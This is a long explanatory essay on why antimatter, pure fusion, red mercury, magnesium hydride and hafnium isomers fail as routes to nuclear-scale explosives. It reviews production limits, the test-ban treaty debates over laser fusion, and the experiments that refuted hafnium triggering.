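CERN's Antimatter Factory is the only place in the world that makes slow antiprotons, the kind that experiments can trap and keep. According to Caravita, Cridland Mathad and colleagues (2025), in *CERN AD/ELENA Antimatter Program*, it serves four experiments at once with bunches of 10 million antiprotons every two minutes, day and night from May to November. If each experiment gets its own bunch, that comes to about 6 × 10¹² a year. CERN's *Antimatter* gives a lower rate of 400 million an hour, or 3.5 × 10¹² if the factory never stopped. (The page also gives a yearly total of 300 billion, which looks like a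 slip, since it is less than a tenth of what the hourly rate implies.)

Even at the higher figure, a year's output would release less than 2,000 joules, about as much as half a gram of TNT. Producing enough to match one kilogram of TNT would take about 2,300 years.

Making antimatter also takes far more energy than it returns. CERN makes antiprotons by firing fast protons at a block of metal. Most of the energy goes into other particles, and most of the antiprotons fly off in the wrong direction. CERN's *Can antimatter be used as an energy source?* puts the energy recovered at 10⁻¹⁰ (one ten-billionth) of the energy invested. The table uses that efficiency and the higher figure for CERN's output.

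| Explosion to match | Antiprotons needed | Time at CERN's present output | Energy to make them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram of TNT | 1.4 × 10¹⁶ | 2,300 years | 12 terawatt-hours |
| 1 tonne of TNT | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 million years | 12,000 terawatt-hours |
| 20,000 tonnes of TNT | 2.8 × 10²³ | 46 billion years | 230 million terawatt-hours |

The world generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, so the electricity in the last row equals more than 7,000 years of world output. For comparison, the universe is less than 14 billion years old. These figures understate the difficulty, because they assume that experiments catch every antiproton CERN delivers, when they catch about a tenth. They also count all the energy as blast, although annihilating antiprotons release it as gamma rays and short-lived particles called pions, which are hard to use.

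Published estimates of the efficiency vary. Science in School's *Ten things you might not know about antimatter* gives 25 million billion kilowatt-hours as the energy needed to make a gram, which implies an efficiency about twenty times better than CERN's figure. Even at that efficiency, making enough antimatter for a Hiroshima-sized explosion would take nearly 400 years of the world's electricity. The same article puts the price of a gram at over a million billion dollars, several times what the world economy produces in a year.

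CERN says no one can make an antimatter bomb, because producing enough antimatter for one would take billions of years. It adds that the public was astonished by the atom bomb, which physicists had known for years was a real possibility, but half expects an antimatter bomb, which physicists have long known to be impractical.

Catalysis needs less antimatter than a pure antimatter bomb, but the antimatter still has to arrive all at once. GBAR, an experiment at CERN, has the highest reported number of antiprotons held in one trap, about 64 million, which it collected in just under 35 minutes. Nauka w Polsce's *Rekord antyprotonów przybliża pomiar spadania antymaterii* (2026) describes this as about five times as many as in similar earlier experiments. Annihilating all of them would release 0.02 joules, roughly the energy of pressing two keys on a keyboard. That is far too little to start fusion,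 which takes more concentrated energy than a chemical explosive readily supplies.

Another drawback of the designs that Schmidt and colleagues thought affordable is that they combined fusion with fission, so they would still need fission fuel such as uranium or plutonium.

### Storing it and moving it

Even if someone made 1.4 × 10¹⁶ antiprotons, storing them would be difficult because they would annihilate on contact with any container made of matter. Experiments instead use a Penning trap, which holds charged particles in empty space with electric and magnetic fields.

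Antiprotons are hard to store in large numbers because they all carry the same charge and repel one another, and the repulsion grows with the number in the trap. Enough antiprotons to match the energy of one kilogram of TNT would carry a charge of about 2.2 thousandths of a coulomb. Packed into a ball 10 centimetres in radius, they would put its surface at about 200 million volts, several times the highest steady voltage any laboratory machine has reached. According to CERN, the biggest current traps can hold about a billion antiparticles of the same charge. Matching one kilogram of TNT would therefore take about 14 million full traps. CERN's older *Angels and Demons* page gave a higher limit of about 10¹² particles, but that many antiprotons would release only 300 joules.

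Positrons, which the Air Force was paying for in 2004, are easier to make but worse in this respect. Each annihilation releases about 1,800 times less energy, so storing the same energy takes that many times more particles, and they repel one another just as strongly. In November 2026, *High-rate accumulation of 8.9×10⁹ positrons using a linac-driven buffer-gas trap* (2026) reported collecting nearly nine billion positrons, which would release about 0.0015 joules. Matching the energy of a kilogram of TNT would take nearly three billion such loads.

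Neutral antimatter would avoid the repulsion. An antiproton and a positron can combine into an atom of antihydrogen, which is slightly magnetic, so a specially shaped magnetic field can hold it weakly. The biggest recent gains have been with antihydrogen. In November 2025 the ALPHA team at CERN reported that cooling its positrons with a cloud of laser-cooled beryllium ions let it make antihydrogen eight times faster. *Breakthrough in antimatter production* (Harris) reports that the team collected over 15,000 atoms in under seven hours, while an earlier experiment needed ten weeks to collect 16,000. *Sympathetic cooling gives antihydrogen experiment a boost* (Johnston, 2025) puts the rate of accumulation at more than 20 times the previous record.

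The technique is a great improvement for spectroscopy, because ALPHA can now collect its atoms overnight and measure them the next day. It changes almost nothing for a weapon, because it turns more of the available antiprotons into atoms without making any more antiprotons. The more than two million antihydrogen atoms that ALPHA produced in 2023 and 2024 would together release less than a thousandth of a joule. CERN thinks current technology could store at most 100,000 atoms this way. Nobody stores antihydrogen as a liquid or a solid, which would pack a lot of it into a small space. Caravita and colleagues still describe making even a molecular ion, two antiprotons bound by a single positron, as a significant challenge.

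Stray gas is the other obstacle to storage. Christian Smorra, who leads a CERN project called BASE-STEP to build a portable trap, told Duncombe (2026) in *What the truck* that an antiproton in a standard vacuum chamber lasts about a second before it hits a gas molecule. To keep one for several months, the pressure has to be ten million times lower.

On 24 March 2026 the BASE-STEP team drove 92 antiprotons round CERN's site on a truck, the first time anyone had taken trapped antiprotons out of the building. They travelled about eight kilometres in half an hour without losing any, according to Prisma++'s *Antiproton storage and transport records achieved* (2026). Physics World's *Researchers at CERN transport antiprotons by truck in world‑first experiment* reports that the truck reached 42 kilometres an hour. The team kept antiprotons in the trap for more than a month in all.

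The purpose was to get away from magnetic noise. Smorra's colleagues compare protons with antiprotons very precisely, hoping to learn why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter, and the machinery of the Antimatter Factory disturbs their measurements. They want to take antiprotons to a quieter laboratory in Düsseldorf, but the journey would take about ten hours and the trap can run on its own for only four. CERN Courier's *Antimatter hits the road* (2026) explains that the truck will need a generator to keep the superconducting magnet cold. The vacuum also has a time limit, because the trap's cold walls freeze out stray gas only until a single layer of molecules covers them. Smorra's team calculates that this would take more than a year.

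So antimatter can now leave the place where it is made. But the trap that carried 92 antiprotons weighed about a tonne, and those antiprotons would together release about 28 billionths of a joule, far less than the energy in the truck's fuel.

### Would a factory built for output do better?

The optimists' best reply is that CERN's factory wasn't designed to produce antimatter in bulk. Physicists there want a small number of very slow antiprotons for precise measurements, and the programme's plans, which run past 2040, are mostly to improve those measurements. Judging an antimatter industry by CERN may be like judging the uranium industry by a university laboratory in 1939.

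Greater demand has increased antiproton production before. Fermilab, near Chicago, needed far more antiprotons than CERN's factory does, because its Tevatron accelerator smashed them into protons. Science in School puts the total for the Tevatron, which has since closed, at 15 nanograms, against about one nanogram for CERN. Yet all the Tevatron's antiprotons would have released about as much energy as 650 grams of TNT.

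Making enough antimatter for one Hiroshima-sized explosion a year would require about 46 billion times CERN's present output. Better engineering might well make production a thousand times more efficient, and perhaps much more. Even with a millionfold improvement, making the antimatter for that one explosion would take the full output of about 27 large power stations for a year, and the problem of storing it would remain. A government that could build such a plant could make plutonium far more cheaply, and the antimatter plant would be at least as hard to hide as a plutonium plant.

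In June 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory publicised research that reviewed ways to increase CERN's antimatter production and to make new kinds of antimatter for experiments. Its notice, *Multiplying production of the world’s most expensive material* (2025), lists weapons, fuels and batteries as things antimatter could replace if a plentiful and affordable supply became available "in the distant future". Such a supply is a long way off. The notice estimates that all the antimatter CERN has made since 2000 would barely boil the water for a small cup of tea.

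Antimatter is therefore ruled out by quantity, both as an explosive and as a trigger for fusion. The case is strongest for the explosive, where production falls short by a factor of tens of billions. The laws of physics allow a much better factory, but they limit its efficiency. Uranium and hydrogen already have energy stored in their nuclei, whereas all the energy in antimatter has to be supplied when it is made. Every new antiproton comes with a new proton, so even a perfect process would use as much energy as the antimatter later releases. For a 20,000-tonne explosion, that is about 23 gigawatt-hours, or roughly a day's output from a large power station. This is far less than any process possible now would need, but still far more than anyone could get from the battery in Bostrom's "easy nukes".

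## Pure fusion and the test-ban treaty in the 1990s

Fusion fuel, unlike antimatter, is available, but it is extremely hard to ignite without a fission explosion. In the mid-1990s the American weapon laboratories were planning to ignite tiny pellets of it indoors, one at a time, while their government was negotiating a ban on all nuclear explosions. The negotiators never specified whether igniting a pellet would count as a nuclear explosion.

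### A ban without a definition

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Article I, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), forbids each party to carry out a nuclear weapon test explosion or "any other nuclear explosion". That last phrase comes from the 1963 test-ban treaty, whose negotiators wanted to stop states from passing off weapons tests as peaceful explosions.

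American officials deliberately avoided defining a nuclear explosion. The White House (1997) sent the treaty to the Senate that September with a clause-by-clause analysis. In the part on *Article I*, the administration said it had thought from the outset that a definition was unnecessary and probably "problematic". It also distinguished a nuclear explosion, which the treaty forbids, from a release of nuclear energy, which the treaty does not forbid. Some such distinction was necessary because every power reactor releases nuclear energy.

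Negotiators had a rough idea of which fission experiments the treaty should ban. The United States first wanted to allow nuclear explosions equivalent to up to four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT, then in 1995 supported a "zero-yield" treaty, which would allow no nuclear explosion, however small. According to Peace Magazine, nobody defined zero yield either. The United States and Russia took it to allow experiments in which plutonium never reaches a self-sustaining chain reaction, so that *k* stays below 1. This criterion cannot be applied to fusion, which has no critical mass.

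The answer mattered greatly to the laboratories, which had accepted the treaty in exchange for a programme costing $4.5 billion a year to maintain existing warheads without testing them. Physics Today's *Without Explosions to Test the Aging Nuclear Arsenal* reported in March 1997 that bomb builders were turning to supercomputers and laboratory fusion. The National Academies expected the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser then planned for California, to come closer in many respects to the conditions inside a nuclear weapon than any other facility could. Its builders hoped for fusion releases equivalent to up to tens of kilograms of TNT, well above the four-pound fission release that the negotiators had refused to allow.

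### The case for the laser

In 1997 the American government concluded that the test ban did not prohibit the new facility's energy releases, because they would not be nuclear explosions. It relied on a statement it had made in 1975 at a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most states from having nuclear weapons. The statement said that a millimetre-sized pellet set off by lasers or particle beams, inside a vessel strong enough to contain the energy, was not a "nuclear explosive device". Germany, Japan and other countries without nuclear weapons could therefore do laser fusion research.

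That inference has a gap, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty is about who may have explosive devices, while the test ban is about explosions, including peaceful ones. The event at the centre of a building-sized laser may still count as an explosion, even though the laser is plainly not a bomb. The government's position was stronger in practice, because few other governments seem to have objected. Jones and von Hippel (1998), in *The question of pure fusion explosions under the CTBT*, accepted that most people concerned appeared to regard laser and particle-beam fusion as permitted. A reading shared by the parties to a treaty carries weight in international law even when the wording is awkward.

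Whether the laser was dangerous was a separate question from its legality. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The National Ignition Facility (NIF) and the issue of nonproliferation*, requested by a congressman, concluded that the technical proliferation concerns were "manageable" and that the facility would support American non-proliferation aims. The department also denied that it intended to design pure fusion weapons. Critics of the facility conceded the main technical point. Hisham Zerriffi, a physicist at the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), said that no one could shrink such lasers into a deliverable weapon.

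Some also argued that laboratory fusion protects the test ban, because a government that can check its warheads with lasers and computers has less reason to explode them. *US fusion breakthrough reinforces the case against live nuclear tests*, an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, made this argument after the facility achieved ignition in December 2022.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called the department's August 1995 draft study inadequate in its *Comments on The National Ignition Facility (NIF) and the Issue of Nonproliferation*. The first deficiency it listed was that the machine might fail to ignite anything. Others feared that it would work too well, and both worries were reasonable at the time.

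*The Question of Pure-Fusion Explosions under the CTBT* (Jones, Kidder and von Hippel, 1998) describes a dispute inside the Clinton administration over which fusion explosions the treaty should allow. The three weapon laboratories argued that if small laser-driven explosions were legal, explosions from simpler and cheaper equipment should be legal too. Arms-control officials replied that some of this other equipment might one day become a transportable weapon. The two sides reached a stalemate, and the analysis that went to the Senate exempted laser fusion "and similar experiments" without defining "similar".

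This was the weakest part of the official position. Much of the reassurance about lasers came from their large size, so it does not apply to an experiment that is attractive because it is smaller.

### Setting limits early

Jones, Kidder and von Hippel were moderate critics. Ray Kidder had worked on both nuclear weapons and laser fusion at Livermore before he retired, and Frank von Hippel was a Princeton physicist who had long worked on arms control. The three saw "no immediate danger" that the unclassified research would lead to a militarily attractive weapon. They thought that the United States would have little use for a weak fusion device because it already had compact and powerful warheads, and that terrorists or a state seeking its first weapon of mass destruction would find nerve gas easier to make.

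They still wanted limits because a working pure fusion weapon would bypass the controls on uranium and plutonium that inspectors depend on. They also believed that some of the research had no realistic use except in weapons, since its promise of cheap electricity was extremely unlikely to come true. It seemed imprudent to leave the laboratories without guidance on such work.

Their main proposal was a temporary ban on tritium in the non-laser experiments that worried them most. Deuterium alone is extremely difficult to ignite, but it produces enough neutrons for researchers to take their measurements. Tritium is radioactive and troublesome to handle, so most fusion researchers put off using it for as long as they can, and the ban would have hindered their work little at that stage. This is a good argument for setting a limit early, before anyone's programme or career depends on crossing it.

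Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised the government on nuclear weapons for decades, proposed the second limit. It would have capped each experiment at 10¹⁴ neutrons, equivalent to about a tenth of a gram of TNT. Jones and her co-authors offered both limits as stopgaps until independent experts had reviewed the research as openly as possible.

### If ignition came first

Arjun Makhijani, IEER's president, and Zerriffi took a harder line. In July 1998 they called for a halt to construction of the American laser and the similar Laser Mégajoule near Bordeaux. Their main worry was that once someone had shown that ignition without fission was possible, the laboratories and the military would press to turn it into a weapon. IEER argued that other countries would then be hard to stop, because deuterium and tritium were under weaker international control than fissile material and more of the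 relevant literature was unclassified.

The point about control was correct about the rules, since nobody counts hydrogen isotopes the way inspectors count uranium and plutonium. But tritium is still hard to get because it is rare and very expensive. The barrier to a pure fusion weapon is ignition, which had stopped the United States even though it had plenty of fuel.

The argument is stronger if someone solves ignition with modest equipment. The method could then spread as information, whereas plutonium stays scarce however many people understand it, and each new user would have to pay only for the equipment and fuel. Makhijani and Zerriffi were therefore right that controls on materials would be a poor backup. They had much less evidence that a laser of that size would bring such a method closer. They argued that its results could help researchers working with smaller machines, and the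 Department of Energy's assurances about intentions did not really answer this.

They also thought pure fusion weapons would be more tempting to use, because they could in principle be very small and would leave little fallout. In their view, this would blur the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, a line that had helped prevent nuclear use since 1945.

Their legal argument was that a fusion explosion equal to a few pounds of TNT is a nuclear explosion in the ordinary sense of the words. In a talk that IEER (2000) later published, Zerriffi asked whether a treaty that allowed fusion explosions of ten or thirty pounds, with no set limit, would also allow a hundred or a thousand. The American exemption requires a tiny pellet and a vessel that survives, which rules out anything resembling a bomb, but it sets no numerical limit on the energy released.

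Makhijani and Zerriffi proposed defining a fusion explosion as one that releases at least as much energy as the equipment puts in, a gain of at least one. They admitted that researchers could learn a great deal while staying just below that level, so they also wanted a cap on total output and a ban on tritium in some experiments.

| Proposed rule | Supporters | Effect on the National Ignition Facility |
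|---|---|---|
| Small, safely contained pellets that lasers or particle beams ignite do not count as explosions | US government | Free to operate and to ignite fuel |
| No tritium in certain non-laser experiments | Kidder, Jones and von Hippel | None |
| No more than 10¹⁴ neutrons from any fusion experiment | Zerriffi and Makhijani, using Garwin's figure | Free to operate, but far below ignition |
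| No fusion release as large as the energy put in | Zerriffi and Makhijani | Free to operate, but never to reach ignition |

The rules really would have had different consequences. The shot of December 2022 released about 11,000 times as many neutrons as Garwin's figure allows.

Two of IEER's legal claims go too far. One is that even building the lasers was illegal, because the treaty obliges states to "prevent" nuclear explosions as well as refrain from them. The administration read that duty as applying to other states and private groups on a country's territory. The negotiators had also rejected a proposal to ban preparations for a test, partly because preparations were too hard to define. If the treaty allows states to prepare for an ordinary nuclear test, it presumably allows them to build a laser.

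The other doubtful claim was that the treaty clearly intends to constrain new weapons. Many governments wanted it to, but the Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, reported that France, Britain and the United States categorically refused to make curbing weapon development an aim of the treaty and would accept only a statement that it would be a consequence. Makhijani and Zerriffi also blamed fusion research in part for India's refusal to sign, although the Acronym Institute thought India had its own motives.

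### Bethe's letter to Clinton

Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, went further than either group while being more doubtful that the weapon would work. On 25 April 1997, at the age of 90, he wrote to President Clinton and urged him to declare that the United States was not working on new weapons of mass destruction of any kind, including pure fusion weapons. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Prominent Physicist Urges US Ban on New Nuclear Weapons* (1997) prints long extracts. (The transcript has "pure-fission" weapons, evidently a slip, since Jones and her co-authors quote the letter as "pure-fusion".)

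Bethe thought success unlikely, but he objected to the attempt because the American laboratories were by far the most likely to succeed, and whatever they invented would in time spread to others and threaten the United States. He argued that success might even give terrorists a new option, and that reports of the attempt alone could damage the country's standing and its campaign for disarmament. He therefore wanted the government to stop funding experiments, computer studies and "even creative thought" meant to produce new categories of nuclear weapon. He supported the programme for maintaining existing warheads and did not think it required this work.

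Jeremy Stone, president of the Federation of American Scientists, called the letter a reverse replay of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb. It also reversed Freeman Dyson's 1960 argument that America should build fission-free bombs first because someone would build them anyway. Dyson and Bethe disagreed about how close America's rivals were. A country that holds back gains little and may lose a lot if others are close to the same discovery, but if it is far ahead, it largely decides when the discovery happens, and its restraint delays everyone.

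The evidence on this was mixed. Papers at a Russian conference in 1992 showed that Soviet laboratories had been trying to ignite fusion without fission since the early 1950s, so America had not been alone in the search. But after some forty years, the Russians reported temperatures still roughly ten times too low for ignition, which supports Bethe's view that little would be lost by waiting. Like the American effort, the Soviet one had failed for decades, though the Russians published some of their results.

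### What governments settled and what they left open

The American government decided for itself in 1997 that the treaty allowed the laser facility, and the project went ahead. No international body has ruled on the question. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, so the administration's analysis never became part of a ratified American commitment. Makhijani and Zerriffi had wanted a review conference to issue a formal opinion, but the treaty provides for such conferences only after it enters into force.

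The treaty still has not entered into force. It needs ratification by nine more states, according to the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms-control experts. The European Leadership Network (2025) describes the treaty as "in limbo" and lists Russia's withdrawal of its ratification among recent setbacks. States that have signed must still avoid acting against the treaty's object and purpose. Since it opened for signature in September 1996, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are definitely known to have tested nuclear weapons.

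Later American statements have made the position on fusion less clear. The Deep Cuts Commission quotes State Department fact sheets that describe a forbidden test as a "self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". "Supercritical" means that *k* is above 1, which is a condition for fission, so the phrase, read literally, would not cover a pure fusion bomb of any size. Officials can hardly have meant to leave such bombs out and were most likely thinking about existing weapons. The treaty's phrase "any other nuclear explosion" is broad enough to include a pure fusion bomb.

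Current disputes over very small tests are also about fission. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) discusses American allegations of secret testing, including an explosion at China's Lop Nor site. It treats any experiment with a supercritical reaction as a breach of the zero-yield standard.

Lawyers still dispute whether the treaty allows laboratory ignition. John Burroughs of the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy says ignition is unquestionably a nuclear explosion, and concludes that the treaty on its face prohibits it. He also gives the opposing argument, that these experiments are tiny and contained within an enormous building, and so are nothing like a warhead test. Burroughs seems right about the treaty's plain language, but governments have treated such experiments as permitted for nearly thirty years. A test of a pure fusion weapon would be much harder to defend, since it would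 meet none of the conditions in the 1975 statement. The unsettled cases are the "similar experiments" between these two, which the administration could not agree how to define.

### Red mercury

While physicists argued about pure fusion weapons, which nobody had, swindlers were selling a mysterious Soviet substance called red mercury as the key ingredient. Reports of it appeared in the Soviet press in the late 1980s, according to *The Curious Case of Red Mercury* (Camp, 2013). Pravda described it as a superconducting material for nuclear explosives, stealth coatings and guided warheads. Later reports claimed that a lump no bigger than a baseball could cause a tremendous nuclear explosion.

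Some serious newspapers gave the story at least some credence. The Sunday Times' *Red Mercury* (October 1992) acknowledged that many Western scientists thought the substance was a hoax, but reported prices of up to £1 million a pint and growing evidence that Iraq and Libya believed in it. The collapse of the Soviet Union made the story more plausible, because nobody outside knew exactly what its laboratories had made or who was guarding it.

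A baseball-sized ball of mercury weighs about 2.8 kilograms. If that weight of a mercury compound released as much energy per gram as TNT, it would release millions of times less energy than the Hiroshima bomb, a difference that no rearrangement of electrons could make up.

Samuel Cohen, the RAND physicist often called the father of the neutron bomb, wrote in 2003 that red mercury was a real Russian material that could set off a pure fusion weapon. Comparing its energy with that of the Hiroshima bomb doesn't refute this claim, because a trigger does not have to supply the energy of the whole explosion. But Cohen's credentials don't outweigh the evidence against the material. No one has ever produced it, and the samples police seized were mercury oxide, mercury iodide or ordinary mercury with red dye in it. The International Atomic Energy Agency and Lawrence Livermore both concluded that no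 such substance existed, and ChemEd X's *The Doomsday Scam by C. J. Chivers* (2015) cites a 1998 paper to that effect by Livermore scientists.

No one has established where the story began. Camp thinks it was probably a Soviet or Russian sting, meant to reveal who was trying to buy a cheap bomb. Another theory is that American agents started it in the hope of trapping terrorists. Mark Hibbs, who investigated the rumours as a journalist, said in the BBC's *'Red mercury'* that Russian scientists had described "red mercury" as a nickname for a known nuclear isotope. Neither the Russian nor the American government would confirm or deny this. Governments normally stay silent about weapon materials, and this helped the swindlers, because no government would tell a customer what the real ingredients were.

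People have kept trying to buy red mercury since it was debunked. In 2004 British police arrested three men after an undercover tabloid reporter offered them nearly a kilogram. The prosecutor told the jury it was irrelevant whether red mercury existed, and the jury acquitted all three. The New Republic's *ISIS is trying to get its hands on red mercury* summarises a 2015 New York Times investigation into the Islamic State group's attempts to buy some. In southern Africa, people died trying to extract it from old landmines. The attempts to buy red mercury show that some groups would pay for a way around uranium and plutonium, but not that one exists.

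### The "hydrogen bomb" of 2025

On 20 April 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that China had tested a "non-nuclear hydrogen bomb". The experiment was genuine. Researchers at a state shipbuilding company had set off two kilograms of magnesium hydride, a powder that stores hydrogen, and published the results in a Chinese journal. The hydrogen burned in air, the same chemical reaction that occurs when a hydrogen balloon catches fire.

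The word "hydrogen" led some reports to link the device to nuclear weapons. Army Recognition's *China tests new type of hydrogen bomb* (2025) presented it as bridging the gap between conventional explosives and nuclear weapons, and Israel Hayom (2025) called it a "2-kilogram hydrogen bomb". Social media accounts in China went further and claimed that it was 15 times as powerful as TNT.

A blog post on the Chinese platform WeChat, which Pekingnology's *On the "non-nuclear hydrogen bomb"* quotes at length, traced the number to measurements in the original paper. The fireball stayed above 1,000°C for about two seconds, some 15 times longer than the 0.12 seconds for a similar mass of TNT. But the blast was weaker, and the highest pressure the researchers recorded was 39.7 per cent of what the same mass of TNT produces. Liu Yadong, a former chief editor of China's Science and Technology Daily,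 called the phrase "non-nuclear hydrogen bomb" a paradox. Two kilograms of deuterium and tritium, fully fused, would release as much energy as about 160,000 tonnes of TNT.

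## The hafnium controversy, 1998 to 2008

Unlike red mercury, hafnium-178m2 exists, and nobody disputes how much energy it holds. It is a form of the heavy metal hafnium with 178 protons and neutrons in its nucleus, and "m2" means the nucleus is in the second of its long-lived excited states. Each nucleus stores 2.45 million electronvolts. The half-life is 31 years, so a sample releases half its stored energy in that time, mostly as gamma rays.

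In 1999 a group in Texas reported that X-rays could speed up the decay of a hafnium isomer. If this was true, and if the effect could spread from nucleus to nucleus, hafnium might make an explosive far more powerful than TNT. At the end of 2002, after two experiments and two expert reviews had gone against the claim, the Pentagon set up a panel on producing the isomer.

### Why the isomer lasts for decades

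An excited nucleus usually emits its energy as gamma rays almost at once. Each gamma ray also carries away some of the nucleus's spin, normally only a unit or two. Hafnium-178m2 has 16 units of spin and hafnium-178 in its lowest state has none, so the isomer can't reach the lowest state in one step. The state it decays to has 13 units, according to *178Hf IT decay (31 y)*, a compilation of measurements by NNDC, the American nuclear data centre. That state is only 12.7 keV (thousand electronvolts) lower, and a nucleus is very slow to emit a gamma ray that must carry away three units of spin with so little energy.

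The direction of the spin slows the decay much further. The nucleus is shaped like a rugby ball, and in the isomer all 16 units of spin lie along its long axis. Physicists call the amount of spin along that axis *K*. In the state below, *K* is 8, so the nucleus has to change *K* by eight units while emitting a gamma ray that carries only three. No law strictly forbids this, but each of the five missing units makes the decay about 100 times slower, as James Carroll explained in a 2005 report for Youngstown State University. Together, the five make it about ten billion times slower. This fits the data centre's figures, which put the transition rate at least two billion times below the usual estimate for a single proton or neutron changing orbit.

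Triggering is meant to avoid this obstacle. If the nucleus has a state slightly above the isomer in which *K* is not sharply defined, an X-ray could lift it to that state, from which it could decay quickly. Carl Collins of the University of Texas at Dallas helped to show in the 1980s that this works for an isomer of tantalum. That isomer was useless as a source of energy, because releasing its 75,000 electronvolts took gamma rays of 2.8 million electronvolts. Hafnium looked far more attractive because it stores over 30 times as much energy per nucleus, and Collins hoped that a photon (a particle of light or X-rays) of much lower energy would trigger it.

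### The dental X-ray machine

Collins's team sealed less than a microgram of the isomer in a plastic container and irradiated it with a second-hand dental X-ray machine. Most of the X-rays had energies around 30 keV, and none exceeded 90 keV. The team compared the gamma rays the sample emitted when the machine was on with those it emitted when the machine was off. In January 1999 the team reported in Physical Review Letters that 495 keV gamma rays were 6.3 per cent more frequent with the machine on, with an uncertainty of 2.2 percentage points. Gamma rays at 426 keV were 2.0 per cent more frequent, with an uncertainty of 1.3 percentage points.

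These results are weak. The larger rise is 2.9 standard deviations, which chance alone would produce in a given gamma line about once in 500 tries, and the spectrum contained more than a hundred lines. One consistency check favoured Collins. The 426-keV gamma rays are emitted later in the decay, after the nucleus has been held in a second isomer with a half-life of four seconds, so the detector should have recorded only about 30 per cent of their increase, and it did. But the uncertainties are so large that the ratio could have had almost any value.

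Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who was about to become chief scientist of the American arms-control agency, couldn't see any effect in the paper. He recalls in *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb* that almost as many lines had weakened under the X-rays as had strengthened, and that the difference between the two spectra looked mostly like noise.

Theory was a bigger problem than statistics. A dental X-ray machine is a weak source, so the nuclei could respond to it by several per cent only if they absorbed X-rays extraordinarily well. Physicists measure this with a cross section, the size of the target that a nucleus presents to an incoming photon. Collins's result implied an absorption of 10⁻²¹ cm² keV (cross section multiplied by energy). Within weeks the journal received three comments in which critics, according to Physics Today, put this at a million times what nuclear theory allowed.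 A Livermore report, *The (178m2)Hf Controversy*, gives a factor of about ten million. The only explanation the critics left open was that the electrons around the nucleus might somehow be passing energy to it.

### Zimmerman's questions to JASON

Zimmerman learned how seriously the government was taking hafnium when a Defense Intelligence Agency official briefed him. The Pentagon seemed to have estimated that a five-pound hafnium hand grenade could explode with the force of 2,000 tons of TNT. Analysts also suspected that Russia was ahead. They couldn't identify the purpose of a large, expensive Russian site, and because Russians had shown interest in isomers, they guessed that it was for isomer research.

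He asked the JASON group for an independent opinion. His colleagues at the State Department asked why the matter concerned them, and the reason was the test-ban treaties. Supporters of isomer weapons argued that a bomb without fission or fusion would not be a nuclear weapon, so the United States could test it despite the 1996 treaty, and even in the open air despite the 1963 treaty. The department's lawyers called this nonsense. They seem to have been right, since the 1996 treaty bans "any other nuclear explosion" and the energy would have come from nuclei. But nobody had tested that interpretation, and the simplest way to settle the dispute was to find out whether such a bomb could exist.

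Zimmerman asked JASON whether the proposed mechanism agreed with known physics, whether Collins had demonstrated an effect, and whether a practical way to make large numbers of the nuclei decay almost simultaneously was likely within 20 years. He reports that JASON answered "no" to all three questions. The panel, led by the Caltech theorist Steven Koonin, called the experiment "poorly characterized and ill described" and its result implausible from the start. It still recommended a decisive test at a synchrotron, a machine that produces extremely bright X-rays by sending electrons round a ring at nearly the speed of light.

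### The tests at Argonne

John Becker of Livermore took up the suggestion with colleagues from Argonne and Los Alamos. *Search for X-Ray Induced Acceleration of the Decay of the 31-Yr Isomer* (Ahmad, Banar and colleagues, 2001) describes their experiment, which used the Advanced Photon Source at Argonne, near Chicago. The details of the experiment show how large the effect should have been.

The proportion *e* by which X-rays should speed up the decay is roughly

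*e* = (*τ* / *A*) × *φ* × *σ*

where *τ* is the average lifetime of the isomer (1.4 × 10⁹ seconds), *A* is the area the X-rays cover in square centimetres, *φ* is the number of X-rays per second for each keV of energy, and *σ* is the absorption. For the dental machine, *A* was 0.8 and *φ* about 2 × 10¹⁰. With Collins's value of 10⁻²¹ for *σ*, the formula gives about 0.04, the 4 per cent rise he had reported.

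At Argonne, *φ* was about 5 × 10¹⁴ and *A* was only 0.03, so the same *σ* gives an *e* of more than 20,000. If Collins was right, the sample should have given off gamma rays at more than 20,000 times its natural rate, an increase that would have been obvious without careful statistics.

The team also looked for delayed gamma rays from the four-second isomer. It shone the beam on the target for 11 seconds, then shut it off and counted gamma rays for 22. Nuclei that the X-rays had triggered would pause in the four-second state, so most of the extra gamma rays would arrive in the first half of the counting period. The team repeated this for hours with three targets, two detectors and two beam settings, and found no difference between the halves to within 2 per cent. The absorption between 20 and 60 keV must therefore have been below 2 × 10⁻²⁷, about 500,000 times less than Collins's figure.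 In case triggered nuclei skipped the four-second state, the team also searched for extra gamma rays while the beam was on. It found none, but this search was about ten times less sensitive.

In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated Decay of Nuclear Excited State* (2001), Becker said that the original findings were so significant that they deserved a repeat. By this account, he had not set out to debunk them.

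Collins replied that his newer experiments suggested the trigger was an X-ray of less than 20 keV, which the aluminium in the Argonne targets would have stopped before it reached the hafnium. The objection had some substance, because aluminium does absorb low-energy X-rays, and the team had mixed its hafnium with aluminium powder behind an aluminium window. This made the test less sensitive to such X-rays, but Ahmad and his colleagues had allowed for the absorption when they calculated their limits. Even at 8 keV they could exclude anything above 5 × 10⁻²⁶, which is 20,000 times below the original claim.

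The team closed the gap anyway in 2002 by repeating the experiment with a beam and target chosen for energies below 20 keV. It plated the isomer in thin layers onto discs of beryllium, a metal that lets low-energy X-rays through. Ahmad, Banar and colleagues, in *Search for X-ray-induced Decay of the 31-year Isomer of 178Hf*, report no significant change at any X-ray energy at which anyone had claimed triggering.

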